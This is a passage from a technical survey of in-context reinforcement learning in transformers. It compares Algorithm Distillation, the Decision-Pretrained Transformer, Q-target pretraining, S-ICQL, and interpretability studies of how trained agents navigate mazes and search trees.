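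Their method estimates a separate linear Q-function around each state. To estimate the value of action a in state s, it retrieves the recorded transitions whose starting states are closest to s and puts them in the prompt of a linear transformer. The network starts from the same weights as the TD construction for policy evaluation, except that the features describe state–action pairs. They fix almost all the weights and train only one matrix per layer, which adjusts the direction and size of the update. After L layers, the network outputs w_s·φ(s,a), where w_s depends on the retrieved transitions.

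Despite the method's name, the attention layers use the next action recorded in the dataset, as SARSA does, rather than taking a maximum over actions, as Q-learning does. The improvement over the recorded behaviour comes from how Xu and colleagues train the whole system. Their value loss treats errors above and below the target differently, and their policy loss gives more weight to actions that look better than average.

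Xu and colleagues report improvements of up to 16.4 per cent on simulated kitchen tasks, 8.8 per cent on locomotion and 6.3 per cent on tasks with a robotic hand. These results suggest that local value estimates are useful and that attention can provide them in settings far more complex than nine-state environments. The researchers wrote the update into the weights, so the results are not evidence of emergence. The accompanying theory assumes that attention estimates w_s accurately and derives the quality of the policy from that assumption, so it does not establish how accurate the estimate is.

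Attention is used this way only during training. The finished policy is a separate network that chooses actions without retrieving transitions or estimating a local Q-function.

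## Transformers trained on learning histories, optimal actions or value targets

The control networks in the previous section learned by copying an update of w. Most in-context reinforcement learning agents are trained only to choose actions or predict values from a record of states, actions and rewards. If such an agent runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass, it learned that algorithm without being trained to copy the algorithm's updates.

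| Method | What the prompt contains | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Several episodes from another agent's training | That agent's next action |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Transitions from one task | The best action in a given state |
| Q-Target Pretrained Transformer | The history of the current task | Reward plus the estimated value of the next step |

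### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the whole course of another agent's learning. They first ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many related tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy episodes to its last competent ones. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it, with the loss

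−Σₜ log P(aₜ | earlier observations, actions and rewards; current observation)

This is ordinary imitation on unusual data. Actions get better over the course of a learning history, so a network that sees several episodes has to predict actions that are slightly better than those in its prompt. Laskin and colleagues hoped that it would learn how to improve, and not just learn one fixed policy. The first signs of improvement appeared when the prompt was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning required a prompt of two to four episodes.

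During testing, the prompt starts empty and fills with the transformer's own actions and their results. Once it is full, new transitions replace the oldest ones.

| Environment | Task | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose among 10 arms, 100 times | UCB, which favours arms it has rarely tried |
| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, 20 steps per episode | A3C, an actor-critic method |
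| Dark Room (Hard) | The same on a 17 × 17 grid, with a single reward | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door, 50 steps per episode | A3C |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform using camera images, 50 steps per episode | DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network |

The transformer improved with experience in all of these environments. It eventually matched RL², the recurrent network trained to earn reward, in the grid environments and came within 13 per cent of it in Watermaze. RL² trained on a billion steps of interaction, while the transformer trained only on recordings. A control network that Laskin and colleagues trained on expert episodes alone failed to improve in most environments.

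A recurrent network used in place of the transformer also learned in context, though less well, so the behaviour does not require attention.

#### Why it learned faster than its source

Laskin and colleagues report that the transformer needed much less experience than the algorithm it imitated. They attribute this to the training records. A3C ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and the copies shared what they learned, but each copy's experience was recorded separately. Each record therefore shows a policy improving much faster than it could have from that copy's experience alone. For a source with only one copy, the researchers kept every tenth episode, reducing 2,000 episodes to 200, and the transformer again learned faster than its source.

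The gain is real, but it suggests that the transformer was not carrying out the source's own updates. If it reproduced A3C's updates exactly from one copy's experience, it would improve as slowly as A3C. To match the recorded improvement, it has to learn more from each episode, and it can do so because it learned what the tasks have in common from 2,000 earlier histories. The comparison does not count that pretraining data, whereas the source starts every task from scratch. The source also reached slightly higher final performance.

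In Watermaze, the source algorithm was a Q-learner. The transformer received its observations, actions and rewards but not its Q-values, and the training loss did not reward inferring them.

### A simpler explanation for the improvement

Some readers took Algorithm Distillation as evidence of a mesa-optimizer. Critics replied that a much simpler rule would explain the Dark Room results. Under this rule, the agent returns to where a reward occurred if the prompt contains one, and otherwise wanders. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, which stays the same between episodes, so a single reward identifies the task. An agent that follows this rule infers the task and then walks to a known location, without ever estimating a value.

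The critics suspected that the transformer had also learned to estimate how competent the agent in its prompt was. It would act poorly after poor episodes and a little better after better ones, so it could continue a rising performance curve while using the rewards only to locate the goal.

The failure of the expert-only control is compatible with this account. Every expert episode reaches the goal, so the control network had no training examples of what an agent should do when no reward arrives. It may have selected one location and kept returning there.

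One reply to the critics is that Watermaze is a much larger problem than Dark Room, with camera images and infinitely many possible goals. Another is that a model trained to predict behaviour can easily simulate a learning agent, so the transformer may run a crude version of the source algorithm even if the simple rule explains part of its success. The transformer also improved faster than the source, while a network that merely continued the usual performance curve should be just as slow. But the records it trained on also showed faster improvement than the source, so this is weak evidence against the critics.

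The paper's other experiments help to varying degrees.

Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 tasks, and the transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of them, so it cannot have memorised a solution to each. But there are only 81 positions, so in 2,000 random tasks each would hold the key about 25 times, and the rule "return to the places that gave reward" works for every combination of key and door positions. Networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not learn in context, those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best had trained on 1,212 and 2,424. A general learning algorithm and a general rule for finding rewarded places would both need varied training tasks to emerge.

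**Reversed bandits.** The rewards were usually under odd-numbered arms in training and even-numbered arms in testing. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² did much worse than it did on familiar tasks. The transformer therefore cannot have relied on a stored preference for odd arms, which is good evidence that it chose according to the rewards in its prompt. The result is not evidence of TD learning, because a bandit has no later states to pass value back from.

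Laskin and colleagues filled the prompt with episodes from a half-trained agent. The transformer improved on them until it was nearly optimal, and it did so faster when the demonstrations were better. If it had only looked up the goal in the prompt, its behaviour should have jumped to near-optimal as soon as a reward appeared there. The published curves rise gradually, but they are averages over many runs, and averaging runs that jump at different times would also produce a gradual curve.

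The transformer needs only a few episodes in its prompt, although the tests in the grid environments lasted 1,000 episodes. Q-learning keeps refining its estimates for as long as it runs, but this transformer loses each episode from its prompt soon after the episode ends. What it learned from that episode survives only if its recent behaviour still reflects it. This is no handicap in a grid where one reward reveals everything, but it would be a serious one in an environment with random outcomes, where an agent has to average over many visits. Longer prompts could relax this limit, so it is a weakness of these experiments more than of the idea that attention can run a reinforcement learning algorithm.

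On balance, the critics explain Dark Room better. The bandit result shows something more general, though still simple. It would be much stronger evidence if an agent trained on Dark Room then learned a task with a different structure, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

### Training on optimal actions

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without learning histories. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a set of transitions from one task and a query state, and is trained to predict the best action in that state. The transitions can come from random behaviour. Training requires knowing the best action, but at test time the network uses only the prompt. Given a fixed dataset, it takes the action with the highest predicted probability. When it collects its own data, it samples actions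 from its predicted probabilities and adds each finished episode to the prompt.

In bandits with five arms, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling when it collected its own data, although it was not explicitly trained to explore. In Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers trained it on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. When the prompt contained random behaviour with an average total reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. If the prompt included a transition to the goal, DPT went straight there. It did better than Algorithm Distillation on such random data. This makes sense because Algorithm Distillation is trained to improve on the behaviour in its prompt by imitating learning histories, while DPT is trained to predict the best action straight away.

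The labels don't have to be optimal. Lee and colleagues also took the labels and transitions from agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and performance was about the same.

#### The link to posterior sampling

DPT's exploration follows from its training loss. A network that minimises the loss must output, for each action, the probability that the action is best given the prompt D:

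P(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) π*_τ(a | s)

Here τ is a task, P(τ | D) is the probability of that task given the prompt, and π*_τ is its optimal policy. Sampling an action from this mixture is the same as drawing a task from P(τ | D) and following its optimal policy. This procedure is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in the case of bandits. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the pretrained network as choosing actions this way.

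Suppose the goal in Dark Room is equally likely to be in any of 100 cells, and the prompt shows that 40 of them have no reward. The other 60 are still equally likely, so the agent heads for one of those. Once it finds the goal, all the probability falls on that cell and the agent stops exploring. The formula produces this behavior without including a reward for exploring.

Drawing a new action at every step causes a problem in longer tasks. If the goal is either far to the left or far to the right, an agent that draws a new task at each step keeps changing direction. Posterior sampling avoids this by drawing one task and keeping it for the whole episode. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT behaves identically to posterior sampling if the network also receives the states and actions from earlier in the episode, and was trained with optimal actions in that input. After a first step to the left,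 the network then conditions on left having been optimal and keeps going left. The DPT in their navigation experiments lacked this extra input, so it only approximates posterior sampling.

The theorem also assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly, and that the actions in the prompt depend only on what the agent had observed, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Expert demonstrations violate the second assumption. Lee and colleagues saw the effect of violating it in bandits, where a network trained on datasets biased towards the best arm became more cautious about arms with little data.

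The theorem does not cover the held-out goals. None of them could occur in training, so exact beliefs over the 80 training tasks would give them zero probability. DPT still found them, so it must have learned something more general than a list of 80 tasks, perhaps the same rule that the critics proposed for Algorithm Distillation.

Posterior sampling describes which actions the network chooses but leaves open how it computes them. The training labels already contain the result of any planning, so the network could store how to reach each location and use the prompt only to find out which location matters. It could also estimate values from the transitions. *From memories to maps* (2025) examines the internals of transformers trained to navigate to find the strategy they use.

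#### Linear bandits

One DPT result comes closer to fitting parameters. In a linear bandit, the expected reward of action a is w·φ(a), where the features φ are the same in every task and the hidden w differs between tasks. This is a Q-function with one state and no future rewards. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on data from a version of Thompson sampling that treats the actions as unrelated. DPT did much better than that algorithm and almost as well as LinUCB, which is given φ, fits w by regression and adds a bonus for actions whose rewards are uncertain.

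The network therefore used each reward to estimate the rewards of similar actions, as it could by fitting w. It had to learn a substitute for φ on its own. But the researchers compared only performance, which doesn't show that the network computed a regression, because a network can share information between actions without one.

### What supervised pretraining imitates

*Transformers as Decision Makers* treats Algorithm Distillation and DPT as cases of one scheme, in which one algorithm collects the trajectories and an expert labels them with actions. In Algorithm Distillation, the expert is the algorithm that collected the trajectories. In DPT, the expert is given the environment and outputs the best action for it. In a third version, the expert estimates the best action from the whole trajectory, including later steps that are not yet in the transformer's input.

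The main theorem shows that the pretrained transformer imitates the expert's average behaviour given the information in the prompt:

P(a | prompt) ≈ E[expert's probability of a | prompt]

For DPT, this average is the mixture over tasks from the previous formula. For Algorithm Distillation, it is the source algorithm, provided the source used only the information in the prompt. But each A3C agent also used the experience of 99 other copies, which the transformer never saw. Under the theorem's logic, the transformer could learn only the average action of all agents with the same visible history. This is another reason not to expect it to copy A3C's updates.

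The guarantee weakens as the model class gets larger and as the expert's behaviour diverges from the data collector's. This divergence can be severe over long trajectories. If the expert takes some action with probability 0.9 at each step and the data collector takes it with probability 0.1, a run of ten such actions is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely under the expert. The training data would then include almost none of the situations that the expert's choices lead to. This problem disappears when the expert and the collector are the same algorithm.

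The paper also proves that transformers can approximate particular algorithms efficiently:

- LinUCB for linear bandits. The transformer solves the regression by accelerated gradient descent, which takes fewer layers than the plain version.
- Thompson sampling for linear bandits, for which the transformer must compute the square root of a matrix.
- UCB-VI for Markov decision processes with a limited number of states. This algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities, then plans backwards through the estimated model, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

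A transformer could also obtain good values from a prompt without Q-learning, by building a model of the environment and planning with it, as UCB-VI does.

These constructions use ReLU attention and show only that transformers with suitable weights can implement the algorithms. The pretraining theorem applies to the network that best fits the data, which gradient descent may not find.

### Q-learning as a training loss

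Imitation has an obvious weakness: if the recorded actions are bad, so are the labels. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* proposes Q-Target Pretrained Transformers (QTPT) as a remedy. The network outputs a Q-value for each action given the history x, and training minimises

(Q(xₜ, aₜ) − [rₜ + maxₐ′ Q(xₜ₊₁, a′)])²

In practice the maximum is soft, and a periodically updated copy of the network supplies the values. Pretraining on this loss changes the transformer's own weights, whereas the updates in the previous section happen in the forward pass.

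The paper states that its training target is "not an architectural claim that every attention layer performs a Bellman update". A Bellman update recalculates a value from the reward and the next state's value. The paper also notes that gradient descent may not find its construction for such updates, which uses a pair of heads for each action.

A small example makes the difference concrete. One of two arms always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the agent has two pulls. The table compares Q-learning run on the prompt, with estimates starting at zero and a step size of 0.5, with the values that minimise the training loss over many such tasks:

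| Prompt so far | Q-learning on the prompt (left, right) | Ideal network trained with the Q-learning loss (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Left paid 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Left paid 1 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |

After an unrewarded pull of the left arm, Q-learning still rates the arms equally. The trained network predicts a reward from the right arm, because one arm always gave a reward in its training tasks. Its estimate of 1.5 before the first pull already includes the benefit of finding out which arm is good. A network that minimises this loss perfectly would therefore not run Q-learning from scratch on its prompt, because it can predict values more accurately by using what it learned about the tasks in training. With more varied training tasks, this knowledge would help less, and the ideal network might behave more like a general learning rule.

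One of the paper's experiments is consistent with this. On bandits with five arms and ten pulls, choosing at random earns 3.33 less expected reward than always pulling the best arm, and the best possible strategy for an agent that knows the task distribution earns 1.67 less. QTPT earned 1.78 less after training on 5 million transitions, and so did RL², which trained directly on reward. Because two different training objectives led to nearly the same performance, we can infer little about what the network computes from the use of Q-learning in training.

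#### How much the loss helps

The practical benefit is clear when the data are bad. The main comparison used linear bandits with ten arms and 200 choices. The baseline was a transformer trained to predict the recorded actions, which came from random choice, from LinUCB or from a mixture. The table gives the total reward lost compared with the best arm, averaged over five training runs:

| Share of trajectories from LinUCB | QTPT | Imitation of recorded actions |
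|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0 | 220.9 |
| 50% | 36.2 | 140.0 |
| 100% | 38.1 | 46.3 |

The baseline trained on random data learned to act randomly, as expected. Lee and colleagues designed DPT to use optimal actions as labels even when its prompts contain random ones, so this baseline is not a comparison with their method.

In Dark Room, QTPT trained on random data earned 14.5 with the history in its prompt and 0.4 without it. It earned 9.3 when the target used the actual sum of later rewards instead of a bootstrapped estimate of the next value. QTPT therefore needs the history, and bootstrapping seems to help, although the reported uncertainty covers variation between test episodes, not between training runs.

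The original bandit network used ReLU attention, and switching to softmax attention raised its loss on random data from 30.9 to 197.3. Later runs with small networks in the style of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen2, language-model designs that normally use softmax, had losses of about 33 to 34. The increase was therefore probably due to the particular set-up, not a general limit of softmax.

QTPT also shares Q-learning's tendency to overrate actions that are missing from the data. In one test, the recorded agent used only seven of ten arms. In 21 per cent of tasks, QTPT's last choice was an unused arm that was worse than the best of the seven. A version with a hard maximum and no separate copy of the network did so in 26 per cent. The network learned these errors during training, and once its weights are fixed, it can correct them only through new evidence in the prompt.

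#### Scalable In-Context Q-Learning

*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to simulated robots. Its method, S-ICQL, first trains a separate network to compress recent transitions into a short description of the task by having it predict rewards and next states. S-ICQL then freezes this network and gives its descriptions to a transformer, which outputs a policy, a value function and a Q-function.

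S-ICQL trains its value function, V(s), and its policy with the same kind of losses as the method of Xu and colleagues. These losses avoid taking a maximum over all actions, which would include untested ones. For example, suppose two equally common recorded actions have Q-values of 0 and 1. If the loss counts errors nine times as much when V(s) is too low as when it is too high, V(s) settles at 0.9.

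Average returns on new tasks from the same distribution were as follows (higher is better, and the speed task has negative scores):

| Method | Dark Room | Running at a target speed | Running in a target direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-ICQL | 66.1 | −35.5 | 813 |
| IC-IQL, which adds a Q-learning loss to Algorithm Distillation | 60.1 | −56.5 | 713 |
| Algorithm Distillation | 42.7 | −67.4 | 215 |
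| DPT | 22.1 | −78.4 | 591 |

Other tasks were closer. On a robotic pushing task, S-ICQL scored 653 and IC-IQL 646, a difference well within the margin of error.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with one component removed at a time. In the direction task, training without the Q-learning losses reduced the return from 813 to 784, and giving the transformer raw transitions instead of task descriptions reduced it to 694. In the speed task, the Q-learning losses mattered slightly more than the descriptions. In a plot of the descriptions, those for similar target speeds lay close together along a line, and those for target directions formed a ring. S-ICQL thus has an explicit mechanism for inferring the task, which accounts for much of the method's success.

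S-ICQL's Q-learning happens during pretraining. Liu and colleagues trained S-ICQL on mediocre trajectories and tested it on the same tasks. Its returns exceeded the best in the data, whereas those of DPT and the version without Q-learning never did. S-ICQL had combined good parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. But because it had trained on these tasks, the combined solutions could already have been in its weights before it read the prompt.

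### Tasks outside the training distribution

An agent that learns from its prompt should cope with tasks unlike those in its training, where stored solutions should fail. The performance guarantees for DPT and QTPT give little assurance of this, because both contain a constant for how much more likely a task can be in testing than in training. If a test task could never occur in training, the constant is infinite and the guarantees put no limit on how badly the agent performs.

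*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* tests QTPT on only mildly shifted tasks. It draws each entry of w uniformly between 0 and 1 for training and from a bell curve over the same range for the shifted tasks, so the new tasks are mostly near the middle of the training range. QTPT did better on them than on the original distribution, but this shows little about how it would handle unfamiliar tasks.

Liu and colleagues set a harder test. They trained on the lower part of the range of target speeds or directions and tested on the rest:

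| Method | Higher speeds than in training | Directions outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| S-ICQL | −83.5 | 665 |
| IC-IQL | −101.9 | 540 |
| Algorithm Distillation | −112.5 | 159 |
| DPT | −137.3 | 205 |

All four scored worse than on familiar tasks, though part of the drop in the speed task may be because running faster is harder. In the direction task, DPT lost about 65 per cent of its return and S-ICQL lost 18 per cent. Some adaptation remains after a shift of this size.

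This result need not come from reinforcement learning in the forward pass. The agents get only a few episodes on each new task, whereas PPO made no significant progress from scratch in 40 episodes of Dark Room, a far simpler environment. The ability to run must therefore come almost entirely from the weights, and the prompt mainly has to indicate how fast or in which direction to run. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to structure that the old and new tasks share, such as the mechanics of the robot's body. Neither paper tests whether agents can learn tasks without this shared structure.

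## What was found inside a transformer trained to navigate

The behaviour of the agents in the previous section could not show whether they ran a learning algorithm or did something simpler. In *From memories to maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to navigate unfamiliar mazes, then searched inside it for two textbook mechanisms. One was model-free learning, which estimates values from experience without representing where actions lead. The other was model-based learning, which represents where actions lead and uses this to plan. They found neither in its standard form. Instead, the network did part of the computation in advance and stored the results in the tokens that held its past experience.

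This tests whether an agent's forward pass runs a reinforcement learning algorithm when nobody designed or trained the agent to run one. The hypothesis that the forward pass runs such an algorithm is also behind the TD constructions of Wang and colleagues.

### The mazes and the agent's behaviour

The agent faced two kinds of maze, 5 × 5 grids and branching trees. Each state had a random vector as its code, and every new maze used new codes. The network could not recognise a place from its training, so it had to work out from the prompt which states were connected and where the reward was.

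Fang and Rajan trained it on optimal actions, like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, with transitions from exploring the maze in the prompt.

After finding the reward once, the agent earned close to the maximum return. In over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent by chance, it took shortcuts it had not travelled while exploring, so it was not only retracing its steps. Fang and Rajan gave the same experience to tabular Q-learning and to a deep Q-network, and neither adapted as quickly.

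The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because, like the tests of Algorithm Distillation, it leaves out the transformer's pretraining. Learning speed also depends partly on how many updates the learner makes. If Q-learning repeatedly replayed the recorded transitions, it would eventually find any shortcut they make possible.

The network's depth is better evidence against the simplest form of TD learning. In the TD constructions with a separate feature for each state, information about the reward spreads by one transition per layer, so in this network it would reach only the states within three steps of the reward. In an open 5 × 5 grid, that is 9 of the other 24 states if the reward is in a corner, and 20 if it is in the centre. The agent would have to guess in the remaining states, so it would not earn close to the maximum.

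### How random codes become a map

Fang and Rajan first examined how the network represents states. As experience accumulates in the prompt, the hidden vectors come to reflect the layout of the maze, so that states close together in the maze develop similar vectors regardless of their codes. Fang and Rajan call this process in-context structure learning.

The trained network also showed cross-context alignment, meaning that it represented mazes with different codes in a common form. For example, if the top-left corner has unrelated random codes in two mazes, the network can represent both as the same kind of place after enough experience. Its fixed weights can then apply one rule to every maze. Without alignment, the network would have to relearn a rule such as "the reward is to the right, so go right" for each set of codes.

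Fang and Rajan compare these representations to those of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, brain regions involved in memory and navigation. The resemblance may matter for neuroscience, but it doesn't explain how the network uses a map to choose an action.

### The search for values and plans

Fang and Rajan looked for model-free learning by training probes to recover value estimates from the hidden vectors. They did not find the value signal that a Q-learner would need to choose an action.

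A forward planner simulates the route from its current state to the reward, so it must use the transitions along that route when it makes its decision. Fang and Rajan used attribution, which estimates how much each token contributes to the output, and ablation, which removes information and measures how much performance drops. The results did not fit a step-by-step simulation of the route at decision time.

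Fang and Rajan showed that the decision depends on what earlier layers wrote into the memory tokens, which hold past transitions. Each memory token starts with only one transition, but attention lets it collect information from others. By the time the current state's token attends to it, the memory token may contain facts that no single transition could supply, such as where in the maze the transition took place. They call this caching intermediate computations.

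Caching spreads the computation across the prompt. If twenty memory tokens each compute their own location in parallel, the decision token can look up the answer without reconstructing the maze. This may be how such a shallow network handles routes of up to eight steps.

#### Grids and trees

The information worth caching depends on the maze. In an open grid, the agent can choose the best action from its own location and the reward's. If the reward is three columns to the right and two rows up, going right and going up are both optimal, and the agent does not need to know which states lie in between. The evidence suggests that in grids the network places the current state and the reward on a common map and moves toward the reward.

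Direction is no help in a tree, where two states can be close on paper but far apart along the branches. The optimal rule for a tree is also short:

- If the reward lies somewhere below the current state, take the branch that leads to it.
- Otherwise, go back up.

To follow this rule, an agent only has to know which branches lie on the path from the root to the reward. A tree with six levels of two-way forks has 127 states, but only six choices on that path. Fang and Rajan's analysis of the tree mazes suggests that the memory tokens store information about this path, which the agent uses to decide whether to descend or turn back.

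Both strategies are computational shortcuts that work because all grids share one geometry and all trees share another, and the network could learn both during training. The reward's location and the states' codes still have to come from the prompt. The strategies therefore do more than recognise a familiar maze, but they are much less general than Q-learning, which would also work in an environment with one-way doors or teleporters.

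### Could the probes have missed a value computation?

A failed probe is weak evidence that a quantity is absent. The network was trained to output actions, so it would need only a score that ranks them correctly. Adding a different constant to the Q-values in each state, or multiplying them all by ten, would leave every choice unchanged. A probe for exact discounted values could miss a score shifted or scaled in this way.

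A flexible probe could also output a value that the network never calculates. In a deterministic maze with a single reward of 1, the optimal value of a state depends only on its distance from the reward, which the probe could compute from the locations of the state and the reward. The ablations are therefore more informative than the probes, though directly altering a candidate value signal would be an even better test.

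What a probe finds also depends on where it is placed. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes a network with planning built into its design. The network computes values for the whole map, then uses attention to select the few relevant to the current state. A probe on that final step would detect only those few values and miss the planning. Fang and Rajan found that their transformer also computes in advance, so a hidden value computation would most likely be in the memory tokens.

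A computation of values need not proceed one step at a time either. Suppose the first layer joins pairs of transitions into two-step routes, the second joins those into four-step routes, and the third reaches eight steps, the greatest distance in a 5 × 5 grid. A three-layer network could in principle use this method to find the distance to the reward from anywhere in the grid, without anything that looks like successive TD updates. There is no direct evidence that the transformer does this, but the example shows why ruling out ordinary Q-learning does not rule out other ways of computing values.

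Some methods fall between the two textbook categories. A well-known one, the successor representation, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state when starting from any other, and combines these numbers with the rewards to calculate values. A cached map could serve a similar purpose. Fang and Rajan's negative conclusion is therefore best read narrowly, as a claim that the network does not appear to run incremental Q-learning or to simulate its route at decision time.

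### What training on optimal actions may have caused

The network was trained to reproduce optimal actions, which already contained the result of any planning, so it had little need to compute values. In these mazes, it could reproduce those actions from geometry alone.

Other training targets leave the network less freedom in how it solves the task. The transformer in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* outputs Q-values, so it must compute values by its last layer, whatever method it uses. For policy evaluation, *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* adds to the proofs that weights implementing TD minimise a pretraining loss. No comparable result shows that training on optimal actions should favour TD.

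The tasks matter as much as the target. Suppose a maze contains a reward of 1 two steps away and a reward of 3 five steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the larger reward is worth 1.97 now and the nearer one 0.9, so the larger one is the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.5, the larger is worth 0.19 and the nearer 0.5, so the nearer one is better. A map shows where both rewards are but not which to pursue. If Fang and Rajan's agent had trained on mazes like this, or on mazes where moves sometimes fail, it might have developed something closer to a value function. Testing this would take little compute and would be more decisive than further probing of the original network.

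### Agents trained by reward

An agent trained on reward has no optimal actions to copy, so it has to discover its own strategy. The clearest case is a theorem in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a small transformer that explores a hidden tree. At each node, the transformer sees which node it is at and whether that node is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move down to one of k children or back up. The only reward comes at the goal, and repeating an action at the same node ends the episode.

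The network learns depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end, backs up, and tries the next one. It does this with two softmax attention heads. One finds earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the actions already tried there. The other uses the node's label to raise the score of going up at a wrong leaf and lower it at an inner node.

The least obvious step is leaving an inner node once every child has failed, because the second head still discourages going up. The following scores for a tree with three children per node use weights chosen for illustration:

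| Situation | Each untried child | Each tried child | Going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inner node | 2 | – | −6 |
| One child tried | 2 | −46 | −6 |
| Two children tried | 2 | −22 | −6 |
| All three tried | – | −14 | −6 |
| Wrong leaf | – | – | 6 |

Softmax attention averages over the tried actions, so the penalty on each one shrinks as their number grows. If the penalty starts out large enough, a third of it still keeps all the children below −6, and the agent goes up with about 99.9 per cent probability. Nothing in the network counts the children or estimates the value of a branch.

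Yang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when reward follows, produces this mechanism starting from weights of zero. Training begins on trees of depth 1, where the agent never has to leave an exhausted inner node. On a deeper tree, it therefore succeeds only if it happens to choose the right branch at every level but the last, and its success rate falls roughly as 1/kˡ⁻¹ for depth l and k children per node. Further training on trees of depth 2 teaches the agent to leave such nodes, and it then succeeds almost always on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance. Experiments with three children per node and test trees up to depth 4 broadly agreed with the theory, and the learned matrices resembled the constructed ones.

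However, the environment nearly forces this result. An agent that goes up too early can never return to the branch it left, because that would repeat an action. Any policy that always reaches the goal must therefore fully search each branch before leaving it, which is depth-first search. The researchers also fixed most of the attention weights at zero and trained on easy trees first. The theorem still shows that a single reward at the end can produce the two cooperating heads.

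The agent learns from failures in its prompt rather than from rewards, since the episode ends when the first reward arrives. When some branches were more likely than others to contain the goal, discounting made the agent try the likelier ones first, but it learned that preference during training and stored it in its weights.

Yang and colleagues agree with Fang and Rajan that a transformer can use its experience well without value estimates. Both disagree with an older paper, *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (2020), which introduced an agent trained by reward, the Episodic Planning Network, and reported that it learned a planning procedure resembling value iteration. Value iteration repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its neighbours. The network attaches the current goal to every stored memory, applies the same self-attention layer to the memories several times,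 and only then adds the current state.

That design forces the network to cache, whereas Fang and Rajan's transformer learned to do so during training. The design also gives the network a loop, which suits value iteration much better than three separate layers do. Both findings can therefore be correct for the networks they describe.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conflicts more directly with the idea that trained agents do not plan. It studies an agent trained by reward on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes recovered plans from inside the agent, and altering those plans changed its behaviour accordingly, which is stronger causal evidence than probes alone could give. The planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once. But the agent sees the whole puzzle, so it can plan without first piecing together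 the environment from past transitions. The result therefore provides little evidence about learning from a prompt.

Results from recurrent agents are another reason not to expect textbook quantities. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) examined agents trained with RL², the recurrent method from 2016. An ideal agent needs only a belief state, which summarises how likely each possible situation is given its experience. The recurrent layers of the trained agents did not match these minimal beliefs. In a narrower layer, RL² and a version that also learned to predict its observations matched the ideal outputs about equally well. The predictive version matched the ideal beliefs much more closely, so two agents can act alike and still summarise their experience differently.

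### The same architecture with different training

Experiments that vary the training but keep the architecture fixed are the best guide to how far Fang and Rajan's findings should generalise. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model with 124 million weights, on 4 × 4 grids written as text. Place names changed from grid to grid. One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another learned to read a walk that visited every place once and write the shortest path between two of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the second model on prompts with random walks.

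The text contained no rewards, so none of these models did in-context reinforcement learning. But they had to build a representation of an unfamiliar grid from the prompt, as Fang and Rajan's agent does.

The random-walk model built a map. From about layer 8, a linear probe could recover each place's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers then erased the hidden vectors of all past direction words, such as "NORTH", at successive layers and asked the model to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Erasing them in the early layers reduced accuracy to almost zero, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards did not reduce it. By then the model had moved the information needed to complete the loops out of those vectors. Fang and Rajan describe the same pattern of caching in a network a quarter as deep.

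The shortest-path models recovered gradually, without such a transition, as the erasure moved to later layers. They continued to depend on the direction words throughout the network. Fine-tuning on random walks improved their performance but did not remove this dependence.

| Model | Result on larger grids |
|---|---|
| Random walks | 98.3% of next steps valid on 5 × 5 grids |
| Shortest paths | 3.6% of edge-to-edge paths correct on 5 × 5 grids |
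| Shortest paths, then random walks | 42.2% of paths correct on 5 × 5 grids, 17.4% on 6 × 6 |

A valid next step is easier to produce than a whole path, so the scores are not directly comparable. The erasure experiment is better evidence that the models compute differently.

These results seem to contradict Fang and Rajan, whose agent trained on optimal actions and still formed a map. One likely reason is that the prompts differed. The original shortest-path model was always given orderly walks through the entire grid, and its hidden vectors did not reliably distinguish places on opposite sides of the central axis, a shortcut that suits such walks. Fang and Rajan's agent was given exploratory experience from the start. Predictable prompts may therefore do more than optimal targets to prevent a map from forming, though nobody has varied the two independently.

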